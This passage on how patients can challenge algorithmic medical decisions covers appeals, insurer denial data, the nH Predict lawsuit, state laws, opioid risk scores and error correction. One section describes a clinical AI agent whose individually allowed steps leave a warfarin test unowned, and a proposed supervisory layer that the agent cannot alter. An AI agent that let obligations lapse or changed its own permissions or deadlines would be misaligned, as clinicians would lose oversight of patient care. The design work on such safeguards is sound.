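The law only weakly supports patients who refuse AI. Van Kolfschooten explains that the right to physical integrity lets patients in Europe refuse an AI-driven procedure, but does not guarantee them a non-AI one. The GDPR lets them seek human intervention in an automated decision, but does not entitle them to have a human make the decision instead. The requirement for explicit consent may give them more leverage. If a hospital relies on consent for a fully automated decision, patients must give it freely, and it is hard to see how they could if the only alternative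 is no diagnosis.

People disagree about whether patients should have such a choice. Legal and ethical experts in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops said that the NHS does not generally let patients choose how a laboratory analyses their samples, and that offering this choice might be unethical when resources are short. Others replied that it may be unethical to leave people who distrust AI with no other option.

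The extra time dermatologists need depends on how many patients refuse assessment by software. A clinic that assesses 200 lesions a week could easily examine four people (2%) without software, which would take a dermatologist an hour at 15 minutes each. If 60 people refused, it would take 15 hours, and patients with urgent lesions might wait longer. The clinic could honour every refusal while numbers are low. If numbers rise, it could give priority to people with a specific reason, such as a skin colour the developer never tested, over people who simply dislike computers.

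The alternative is workable only if it is available before the delay becomes dangerous. For a suspicious mole, a dermatologist appointment in ten days is soon enough, but a five-month wait is too long. Staff should also tell patients if the alternative is less accurate, because refusal can harm them too.

Some patients can't refuse in time or at all. Yu notes that explaining AI in advance could delay treatment in a life-threatening emergency, and that unconscious patients, people with delirium and children may depend on others to decide. The patient and the person deciding may disagree, as when a teenager is comfortable with the software and a parent is not. The hospital should settle beforehand who decides. After an emergency, it should tell the patient or family about the AI as soon as they can understand, while a challenge could still change the treatment.

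## Handling a patient's challenge from complaint to remedy

Suppose the patient whose mole scored 12% asks for his photograph, sees that it is blurred and tells the clinic. The clinic needs a procedure that gets him a correct answer in time. There is little published guidance on such procedures. Lyons and colleagues found that none of the submissions they analysed described in detail how a person would lodge a challenge, although many called for a clear and affordable way to do it.

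### The steps in order

The clinic first has to tell the patient that a decision has been made and that he can challenge it. This is easy to forget when the decision is to do nothing, because the clinic may not send a letter about a discharge or a low place in a queue. The clinic should therefore invite objections when it gives the patient the result. If the decision takes something away, such as home care, the notice has to arrive before the change takes effect.

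A patient should be able to object in one sentence, spoken or written, to any member of staff, such as "I think the photo was blurred" or "This mole has been growing". The patient shouldn't have to find a fault in the software. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of social media users in which people who appealed against moderation decisions often had no instructions and sometimes never got a reply. The clinic should therefore confirm at once who is handling the challenge and when that person will answer. Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting people talk directly to the decision-maker, which takes some of the burden off them. In a five-minute call, for example, a patient might mention three months of growth that wasn't covered by the questions on a form.

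Care that is already under way should normally continue until the review ends. Under Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, patients who ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect generally keep the existing service until the decision, though the state may try to recover the cost if they lose. Under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal Medicare programme for older and disabled people, nursing-facility patients get at least two days' notice that coverage will end and can ask an outside body for a fast review. But coverage doesn't continue automatically during the review, so a patient who stays and loses pays for the extra days.

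Patients have large sums at stake. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, cites an average Medicare payment of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility, which would be $640 a day for a 25-day stay. Suppose 1,000 patients appeal, each review takes three days and 950 patients win. If coverage continues during the reviews, the insurer spends $96,000 on patients who lose, or about $100 for each patient it was wrong to cut off. If free care attracted weaker appeals and only 500 patients won, that cost would rise to $1,920 each. Continuing coverage during appeals therefore costs the insurer least per wrongly denied patient when most of the denials under appeal are wrong.

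Sometimes continuing the disputed care is dangerous. If software warns that two drugs interact, a patient who disputes the warning should not simply keep taking both for a week. The clinic needs a middle course, such as a lower dose with daily checks.

The reviewer should not have made the original decision and should have the power to change it. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite research in which people thought an appeal was fairer when a new decision-maker heard it. Alfrink and colleagues add that a reviewer needs more information than the system supplied. A second clinician who looks at the same blurred photograph is unlikely to reach a better answer, but a dermatologist who examines the mole can.

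A review inside the clinic is usually quicker than an outside one, and the clinic can reverse its own decision the same day, but an outside reviewer is more independent. The two work well in sequence, with an internal review first and an outside one if the clinic stands by its decision. A small clinic may have nobody to spare for either, but small clinics could share a reviewer.

Alfrink and colleagues describe a second AI system, outside the organisation, that checks decisions and flags disagreements for a person. They doubt that software could handle the challenge itself, because it can explain how it reached a decision but not why the decision is right. That argument is weaker now that language models readily produce justifications. A better reason for human review is that patients need someone who has authority over their care and will answer for the result.

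The deadline for reviewing a challenge must leave enough time for the patient to object and the clinic to act before the delay causes harm. Suppose a melanoma has to be removed within 28 days of a mistaken discharge to give the patient nearly the same chance of survival as prompt removal would. If he takes 10 days to object and the clinic needs 7 to arrange surgery, the reviewer has 11 days. When a patient challenges a triage score, the whole period may be half an hour, so the reviewer has to be a nurse who is already in the department.

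Medicare Advantage insurers have 30 days to decide an ordinary appeal about care the patient has not yet received, but only 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's health. The insurer must meet the 72-hour deadline if the patient's doctor says that waiting poses this danger. Giving the doctor this say is a sensible rule for hospitals to copy, because the organisation that made the decision should not be the only judge of how urgent the complaint is.

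The reply should give reasons and answer the point the patient raised. It might read, "You said the photograph was blurred, and it was. We took three more, which scored 24%, 27% and 31%, so we are referring you to a surgeon." If the challenge fails, the reply should explain what new evidence would change the answer and who else can look at the case.

The remedy should match the harm the error caused. A patient who objects early may need only an appointment and a corrected record, but one who paid for a private second opinion should also get that money back.

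Finally, the reviewer should send the case to whoever maintains the model, with the software version, the input and an account of what went wrong. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that a named person outside the deploying team be able to trigger a wider review when a predefined condition occurs. Three successful challenges in a month from clinics with the same camera might be one. Developers should be careful about retraining the model on these cases alone, because patients who complain are not a random sample. The model could improve for confident patients and stay as bad for everyone else.

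### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care its Medicaid programme would pay for. Nurses had previously used their own judgement, but under the new system a nurse asked a long list of questions and software sorted the person into a group with a fixed allowance. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, had her allowance cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

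Colin Lecher described the effects in The Verge in 2018. Nurses could not explain the decisions and told people that the computer had made them. Only about 60 of the questions affected the result, and a one-point difference in a few of the answers could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded no foot problems for someone because they were an amputee.

Dobbs and others sued with help from Legal Aid of Arkansas. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal court found in 2016 that the department's notices did not explain the cuts adequately. In a separate state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017. The trial judge barred the algorithm in 2018 because the department had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

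The courts required the department to explain itself, first to each person and then to the public, but neither ruled out using an algorithm to set care hours. Both requirements turned out to matter for accuracy, because the litigation revealed that the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy and had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

Dobbs could hardly have discovered the error at an ordinary hearing. She could have shown that she needed more help, but the officer would have compared her answers with a rule that nobody in the room knew was faulty. Lawyers found the error because they had several clients and could demand disclosure of the method. Alfrink and colleagues recommend a similar approach that doesn't require a lawsuit. They suggest that groups be able to obtain explanations together and that organisations publish individual appeals so that people can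 compare their treatment. Published medical appeals would need careful anonymising, especially for rare conditions.

### Following 1,000 denials

Clinics rarely publish how many diagnoses patients challenge. The best figures come from US insurers, which must report the outcomes of requests for prior authorisation (approval of coverage before treatment). These figures cover all such requests, and nobody outside the insurers knows how many denials software influenced. They measure how well an appeal procedure works rather than the accuracy of AI.

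Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

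*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), examined requests to enter a skilled nursing facility in June 2024 at 19 insurers. The table shows what happens to 1,000 denials under each set of figures.

| Out of 1,000 denials | All prior authorisation, 2024 | Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 |
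|---|---|---|
| Patients or doctors appeal | 115 | 180 |
| Insurer overturns the denial | 93 | 171 |
| Insurer upholds it | 22 | 9 |
| Nobody appeals | 885 | 820 |

The appeals procedure therefore corrects about 93 of every 1,000 denials. That figure may overstate the benefit, because some of the 93 patients won only part of what they asked for and all of them waited longer for care.

More recent figures are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected what the largest insurers published about 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials. The drop from 80.7% may not be real, because this analysis covers fewer insurers, only non-urgent appeals, and percentages that insurers did not all calculate the same way. Insurers also do not have to publish how many people appealed. If the share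 of denials appealed was still 11.5%, insurers overturned about 77 of every 1,000 denials.

Medicaid insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in 2025, and insurers on the federal Marketplace, where people buy their own cover, overturned 43%. One possible reason for the gap between these rates and Medicare Advantage's is that a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds a denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. The OIG has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal. The patients and treatments also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that automatic review explains the gap, but it supports making outside review automatic.

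### What the reversal rate leaves out

Insurers reverse about 80% of appealed denials. The share of all denials that are wrong could be different, because the people who appeal may not be typical of everyone whose request the insurer denied.

Even if every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the 2024 figures would be consistent with very different totals of wrong denials.

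| Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed | Wrong denials nobody appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 62% | 2.6% | 57 |
| 300 | 31% | 3.1% | 207 |
| 800 | 12% | 11% | 707 |

Every row produces 115 appeals and 93 reversals, so no one can distinguish between the rows using the published figures. In the first row, patients and doctors are good at spotting mistakes, and the procedure catches most of them. In the last, they appeal almost at random, and 707 people go without care they should have had.

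Doctors are busy and probably appeal when they expect to win, which would leave mostly correct denials unchallenged. But wrong denials may also go unchallenged, because the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some will die or pay for the care themselves first.

A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Reversal rates also vary widely by type of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that patients who appealed at the same 19 insurers overturned 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals. The rate for nursing facilities was 95%.

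An insurer could cheaply estimate how often its unappealed denials are wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample of them. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points. Hospitals could do the same with patients who accepted a "benign" label.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, part of UnitedHealth Group, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action. Potter (2026) explains the history of the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

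The case concerns nH Predict, software from a UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. News reports often say that it has a "90% error rate". This figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The reversal rate is therefore based on about two of every 1,000 patients and provides almost no information about the other 998.

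The two sides disagree about who made the decisions. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff plan care. The company says its care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's records and decides.

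On paper this is a good design, because it requires a doctor's approval only for the more harmful action. But in a *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict was "the primary deciding factor" and that the company forced nurses and doctors to follow it. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target worked as he describes, staff had very little room to disagree with the prediction, regardless of their job descriptions.

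The court has dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that remain allege breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Both rest on a promise in the company's policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. An insurer that had made no such promise might have faced no claim.

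In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, including staff performance reviews, projected savings and material on its internal AI review board. The company must also identify the staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. Some of the documents date back to January 2017, before UnitedHealth used the software. The judge wanted this baseline partly because a Senate investigation had found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The change in the denial rate cannot separate the software's effect from the contractor's, but performance reviews from before and after might.

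No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed. According to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), on 1 September a judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other changes.

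The new defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It matters here because the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) asks for the extra premiums that customers paid for a service they allegedly did not receive or, alternatively, for compensation for the breach. Either remedy would come more than four years after the case began and more than five years after Lokken's injury. A lawsuit can show how a bad procedure worked and penalise the company that used it, but it can't get a patient back into rehabilitation.

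The OIG's findings add to the concern about naviHealth but don't settle the case. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal, and UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These figures cover requests to enter a facility, while Lokken's dispute was about when his coverage should end. They also don't show what the software contributed to the denials.

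Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Another suit accuses Cigna of letting doctors use a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is accurate, a doctor formally made each decision but could not have read the patient's records.

### Rules for insurers' algorithms

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity from the individual's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes (42 CFR 422.101(c)). Insurers must also follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those exist. February 2024 guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) allows insurers to use an algorithm to assist with these decisions, but they break the rule if the algorithm bases a decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. Insurers must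 reassess a patient before ending nursing-facility care and cannot end it based on a predicted length of stay alone.

The rule came too late for Lokken, and it is hard to enforce because a denial letter looks the same whether or not a doctor read the notes. CMS proposed more specific rules on AI later in 2024 but did not adopt them. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they deny with the help of technology such as AI, which would at least help identify which insurers to examine.

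California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It requires an insurer's software to use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and not to rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the treating provider's recommendation. Regulators can inspect the software.

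Other states followed in 2025 with different wording. Maryland's HB 820 is close to California's law. Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial, so an insurer might comply by adding a doctor who barely reviews the case. To prevent this, Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. Texas went furthest with SB 815, which bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly".

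The Texas wording is the hardest to evade, but it leaves open how much influence counts as making part of a decision. If software sorts requests into "approve" and "needs a doctor", it has not denied anything, but the doctor knows that the software did not approve any of the cases on the list. The records described earlier, of clinicians' views before they see an output, would also help show how much the software influenced the doctor.

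State laws also leave many patients unprotected. They generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical costs directly, and these plans cover most people with insurance through work. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage as well, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped a Californian in Lokken's position.

### People who cannot appeal alone

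All of these procedures depend on somebody objecting, but a patient with dementia may not understand that a decision exists. According to the OIG's figures, insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. The reason for the gap is unknown, and some of these residents may have needed less care than their doctors requested. But many people in nursing homes have dementia, so the group with the higher denial rate is among the least able to challenge a denial.

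If a patient lacks capacity, staff should treat any sign of objection as a challenge. Someone who cannot weigh up a treatment can still push a camera away or ask to go back to the physiotherapist. Relatives, doctors and advocates should also be able to start a review. In England, the Mental Capacity Act provides an independent advocate when a patient who lacks capacity faces serious medical treatment and has no family or friends to consult. The most serious decisions should be reviewed even if nobody requests it.

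Most people who don't appeal have capacity but lack time, confidence or a doctor's office that will do the paperwork. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients have such help and appeal 20% of the time, while the other half appeal 3% of the time, for a total of 115 appeals, as in KFF's figures. If both groups win equally often, appeals correct 81 denials in the first group and 12 in the second. The appeals procedure then makes the results unequal even if the insurer treated everyone alike.

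Simpler forms, interpreters and telephone appeals would help, as would letting the treating clinic object with one click, since its staff already have the evidence. Some respondents in Lyons and colleagues' study argued that the burden should not rest on the people harmed and that organisations should look for errors themselves.

Having an independent clinician review every denial may cost less than it sounds. At 15 minutes each, the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would take about a million hours to review, or roughly 570 people working full time, for a programme with 33 million members. At an hour each, they would take about 2,300 people. An insurer that found this too expensive could start with denials of care that patients need within days.

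### When families disagree

Relatives may disagree with each other as well as with the hospital. Yu points out that the question is then who decides when several people have a legitimate say. Suppose software predicts that a woman will not recover after a cardiac arrest. Her son accepts the prediction, but her daughter says the model was never tested on patients as cold as her mother was when paramedics found her.

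It helps to separate the right to start a review from the right to decide. Either child should be able to ask for a second prognosis, and the doctors should continue treatment until they have it. The daughter's objection is factual, and a specialist can check it. The decision then belongs to whoever the law names, and it should follow what the patient herself wanted.

The pause needs an end date, because continuing treatment can also burden the patient. The hospital might allow 72 hours for an outside specialist's opinion, and longer only if a particular test is pending. If the children still disagree after that, the dispute is probably about their mother's values, and a mediator, an ethics committee or a court will help more than another opinion on the software.

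### When a score discredits the patient

A risk score can also make staff less willing to believe the patient who challenges it. In the United States, doctors and pharmacists often see an opioid risk score beside a patient's prescription history. A widely used product, NarxCare, calculates scores of up to 999 from factors such as doses and the number of prescribers and pharmacies. Its maker says clinicians should not rely on the score alone.

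In 2021 Maia Szalavitz wrote in Wired about a woman with endometriosis who lost access to opioid painkillers and then to her gynaecologist. The woman eventually worked out that her record probably included drugs that vets had prescribed in her name for her dogs.

In *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi describes the harm from these scores as testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker less credence than they deserve because of prejudice. Doctors may treat the score as objective and the patient's account as suspect, and the patient cannot easily challenge the score because its calculation is secret. The ordinary ways of contesting a decision can make things worse, because asking for a particular drug, complaining or seeing a second doctor can look like signs of addiction. Seeing a second doctor may also raise the score.

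Some patients hide an addiction, and a warning about five overlapping prescriptions could prevent a fatal overdose. But the score is evidence about prescriptions and doesn't show whether someone is in pain. If 10% of high scorers misuse opioids, a doctor who assumes they all do will be wrong about 90% of them.

The reviewer should therefore hear the patient before seeing the score, then go through the prescriptions behind it with her so that she can point out the ones that were for the dogs. She may need two corrections, one from the company or pharmacy that holds the data and one from the doctor who acted on it, and the clinic should request the first for her. Her treatment in the meantime needs particular care because, as the FDA warned in 2019, suddenly stopping opioids can cause serious harm, including suicide, in people who are physically dependent on them. Prescribing a few days' supply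 at a time, with a check at each visit, would protect her whether or not the score is right.

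## Undoing a decision in one patient's care

Other people and systems may act on a decision before a successful challenge changes it. Suppose software mistakes noise on a woman's heart tracing for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes. Her doctor accepts the result and prescribes apixaban to prevent clots. Ten days later, a cardiologist looks at the tracing and finds a normal rhythm.

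By then she has taken 20 tablets, and the pharmacy is about to post three more months' supply. Her record lists atrial fibrillation, so a surgeon has postponed her knee operation. Nobody has looked for the real cause of her palpitations, an overactive thyroid.

### Orders, treatments, entries and lost time

| What needs undoing | In this case | What the hospital can set up beforehand | What it can do afterwards |
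|---|---|---|---|
| A pending order | The next parcel of tablets | A holding period, and orders that staff can cancel | Cancel the parcel and get the pharmacy's confirmation |
| A treatment already given | Ten days of a blood thinner | A small first supply and an expiry date | Stop the drug and check for bleeding |
| An entry in the record | "Atrial fibrillation" | A log of the entry's source and recipients | Correct every copy |
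| A lost opportunity | The postponed operation and the missed thyroid disease | A review that goes ahead unless someone cancels it | Restore her place in the queue and test her thyroid |

A holding period keeps a new order inside the hospital's system for a fixed time before anyone acts on it. The right length depends on how quickly staff find mistakes. If they find 50% of wrong orders within two hours and 55% within a day, a two-hour hold provides nearly all the benefit of a 24-hour hold, with much less delay to correct treatment.

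Like an override, a cancellation has to reach every system that acted on the order, so staff should treat the order as active until each recipient has confirmed the cancellation.

A small first supply limits the harm from errors that staff find late. If the woman had received seven days' tablets, with a check before she got the rest, she would have taken at most 14. Starting with a low dose also limits harm when the harm depends on the amount. Neither approach suits a treatment that must work at full strength immediately, such as antibiotics for sepsis.

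An order with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. This can do harm, since a patient who really has atrial fibrillation might have a stroke if her apixaban lapses over a holiday weekend. For drugs like this, it is safer to let the software's permission to manage the prescription expire while the treatment continues.

The log should show who accepted the result and where it went, as well as the input and software version, which the hospital already needs to explain the result. The hospital can then find a surgeon who postponed an operation because of the result, even if the doctor who made the diagnosis has left.

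### Recoverability and the recovery margin

These tools each deal with one action, but some AI systems take many actions over weeks or months, such as booking tests, messaging patients and adjusting treatment. In *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that reversibility is the wrong measure for such systems because it mainly describes individual actions. Recoverability describes the patient's care as it develops. Care is recoverable as long as people can still recognise a problem, stop it, reconstruct what happened and redirect the patient to an acceptable course.

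They call the remaining opportunity to do this the recovery margin, which has at least three parts:

- Biological reserve is whether the patient's body still allows an effective correction.
- Operational reserve is whether staff can monitor, reach and treat the patient in time.
- Epistemic reserve is whether enough reliable information exists to recognise the problem and choose a response.

An action can use up this margin even if it is easy to reverse. Anyone can restore a deleted reminder in a second, but only if they notice it is gone. But a permanent operation may still leave the patient with good options, as in the earlier example of the unnecessary thyroid removal.

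Liu and Liu advise against combining the three parts into one score, because a good value for one can hide a dangerous value for another. For example, a strong patient who lives beside a hospital is still at risk if nobody knows she is bleeding internally. A missing test result counts as uncertainty, never as evidence that the patient is well.

The margin also depends on where the patient lives. A two-week delay may be harmless for someone near a laboratory but risky for someone three hours from one. Giving the software less authority in remote areas could leave people there with no care if no clinician is available to take over. Liu and Liu would compare any restriction with the patient's realistic alternatives, and strengthen local services where possible.

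### Four defensible steps with warfarin

The paper's main example is a patient who takes warfarin after a blood clot in a vein. Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests of their international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how slowly the blood clots. If the INR is too low, another clot may form, and if it is too high, the patient may bleed. Other medicines and changes in health can raise or lower it.

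This patient's results have been stable, but she will be travelling when her next test is due. An AI agent manages her monitoring under a protocol that clinicians have approved.

| What the agent does | Why it is defensible | How it weakens her care |
|---|---|---|
| Postpones the test briefly | The protocol allows a short delay for eligible patients | The latest result gets older |
| Continues the same dose | Her clinician authorised it | The dose now rests on that older result |
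| Tells her that her last INR was in range | It was | She may think her INR is still in range |
| Closes the task of contacting her | It has contacted her | The only reminder may disappear |

No step is clearly a mistake, but after the fourth, it may be nobody's job to make sure the test happens. If a doctor abroad then prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, her INR could rise to a dangerous level while her record still shows a normal result.

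Suppose, for illustration, that the automatic reminder fails 10% of the time, the clinic overlooks a missing result 20% of the time, and the patient forgets the test 50% of the time. If these failures are independent, all three happen together in 1% of cases. Without the reminder, the risk rises to 10%. If nobody at the clinic is responsible for the result either, it rises to 50%, and it is higher still if the reassuring message makes her more likely to forget.

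A hospital that measures completed tasks would miss this, because the agent completed all of them. Liu and Liu cite PatientAgentBench, a test of patient-facing health agents, in which systems completed 93–100% of their tasks but scored only 32–88% on triage quality.

### Open obligations and lapsing authority

Liu and Liu propose a ledger of obligations, a list of everything that still has to happen, with a deadline and a responsible person for each item. Postponing the INR test would create an entry with the new deadline, the clinician who owns it, the place of the test and another way to reach the patient. The entry would stay open after the contact task was closed, until someone had matched a result to this patient, reviewed it and arranged any follow-up, or until an authorised person had cancelled the entry and recorded why. The obligation would pass to a colleague only once the colleague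 accepted it.

They also propose a reauthorisation boundary, the point at which the system's authority lapses until a clinician renews it. This has to come early enough to leave time for a rescue. Suppose the protocol allows the test to be delayed until 28 March. The clinic may need six days: three to reach the patient, two to get a result from a local laboratory and one to review it. The agent's authority should therefore lapse on 22 March unless someone has confirmed the test and the review.

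After that date, the agent may still contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations, but it may not postpone the test again or change the dose. The patient keeps taking her warfarin unless a clinician tells her otherwise. A separate supervisory system enforces the restriction, because an agent that has lost track of a test can't be relied on to detect that the date has passed. The agent must not be able to alter the deadlines or its own permissions.

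The case then goes to the anticoagulation clinic, and to a backup service if nobody there accepts it in time. The clinician has to understand what has happened so far and accept responsibility for the missing test, so clicking "seen" on an alert is not enough. She can later restore the agent's authority for a stated purpose and period.

Liu and Liu make clear that the framework is a proposal that has not been clinically validated. Nobody has shown that the three reserves predict trouble, that anyone can measure them well, or that the framework works better than existing safeguards. Liu and Liu warn that it could produce too many alerts and that clinicians might get used to renewing authority without thinking. It may also add little when a task is short and already ends with a clinician's review.

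The workload depends heavily on how many tests are still unconfirmed when the agent's authority lapses. A clinic with 2,000 warfarin patients who each have a test every six weeks handles about 333 tests a week. If 5% are unconfirmed, staff have about 17 cases a week, which take about three hours at ten minutes each. At 30%, they have about 100 cases, which take about 17 hours. A clinic could start using the ledger now, since a list of unfinished tests needs no new measure of risk. It should try the automatic lapse on a small scale first.

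### Limits before the dose in automated insulin delivery

Nobody can withdraw insulin once it is in the body. A dose keeps lowering blood glucose for hours, and too much can cause seizures, coma or death. Sugar or the hormone glucagon can usually correct the fall if someone notices it. A person wearing an automated insulin pump who is asleep and alone has little chance of noticing and treating the fall, so the system needs limits that apply before it delivers the dose.

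The Omnipod 5 controller adjusts an insulin pump using glucose sensor readings and recalculates the dose every five minutes, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Frequent small doses let it reduce or pause delivery as soon as glucose starts to fall. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it delivers no more than the background rate already programmed for the wearer. Before giving a correction dose, another system, the MiniMed 780G, estimates whether the dose would take glucose below 79 mg/dL in the next two hours, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*.

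The Omnipod 5 controller is not for pregnant women, critically ill patients or people on dialysis, because nobody has evaluated its safety for them. People taking hydroxyurea must not use it either, because the drug can make the sensor read too high, which can lead to an insulin overdose.

The controller can still help within these limits. In a 13-week study of 240 people, the share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 52.5% to 68% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in adolescents and adults. Three people had severe low glucose, which the investigators did not attribute to the automated delivery. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention participants received.

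The fallback can be dangerous too. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* points out that if the preset background rate is wrong, a system that returns to it may leave the wearer with persistently high or low glucose. Clinicians should check that rate regularly, even if the wearer seldom depends on it.

Developers are now applying the same idea to language models. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a model that proposes a dose but can't command the pump. A separate program with fixed rules cuts any dose that would take the insulin still active in the body above the patient's cap. It also blocks everything except background insulin when glucose is nearly low and falling fast.

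Dose limits protect the patient from an absurd dose, but a dose within the limits can still be wrong. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* makes this point about its own safety layer, which caps each dose and how quickly doses can change. If a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40, a dose at a two-unit cap could take her to 30, which is life-threatening. The cap therefore has to fall as glucose falls, and even then it fails if the sensor is wrong.

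In the US, the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) also requires these controllers to log their commands, the confirmations they receive, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. After a dangerous drop in blood sugar, a clinic can use the log to check whether the controller ordered too much insulin or had lost contact with its sensor. The controllers must also keep treatment safe when they lose contact with the sensor or pump.

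### Correcting the record

The false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation could stay in the woman's records for years. Suppose her clinic sends it to the surgeon, the pharmacy and an insurer, and each passes it to two others. Ten organisations then hold the diagnosis, and correcting the clinic's copy leaves nine wrong ones. A doctor who finds the diagnosis in a referral letter, a discharge summary and an insurance form may also take these as three independent pieces of evidence, when all three come from one noisy tracing.

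Patients can spread an error as well, by connecting their records to a consumer chatbot and bringing its summary to their next appointment. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) recommends making clear which platform produced such material, which data it used and when. Hospitals could label their own AI-derived entries similarly: "Possible atrial fibrillation, suggested by software from the tracing of 3 March, not yet confirmed."

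The clinic should add the cardiologist's finding to the record and remove atrial fibrillation from the coded list of current conditions, since other software may read that list but not a written note. It should keep the original diagnosis in the patient's history, because a later doctor may need to know why this patient took apixaban.

In the EU, Article 16 of the GDPR lets patients have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. Under Article 18, the patient can require the organisation to restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks their accuracy.

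Article 19 requires the organisation to tell each recipient of the entry about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the patient asks, it must also tell her who the recipients are. She can then pursue any copies they have passed on. If a hospital resists the correction because the entry accurately records what the doctor believed, she can ask it to complete the entry with the cardiologist's finding, which is harder to refuse.

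The US right is weaker. Under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), patients can request an amendment, and the provider has 60 days to act, which it can extend once by 30 days. The provider can refuse if the information is accurate and complete, or if someone else created it and is still available to correct it. The doctor of the woman whose opioid record included her dogs' prescriptions could therefore be entitled to refuse her request and send her to whoever created the record. A patient whose request is refused can add a statement of disagreement.

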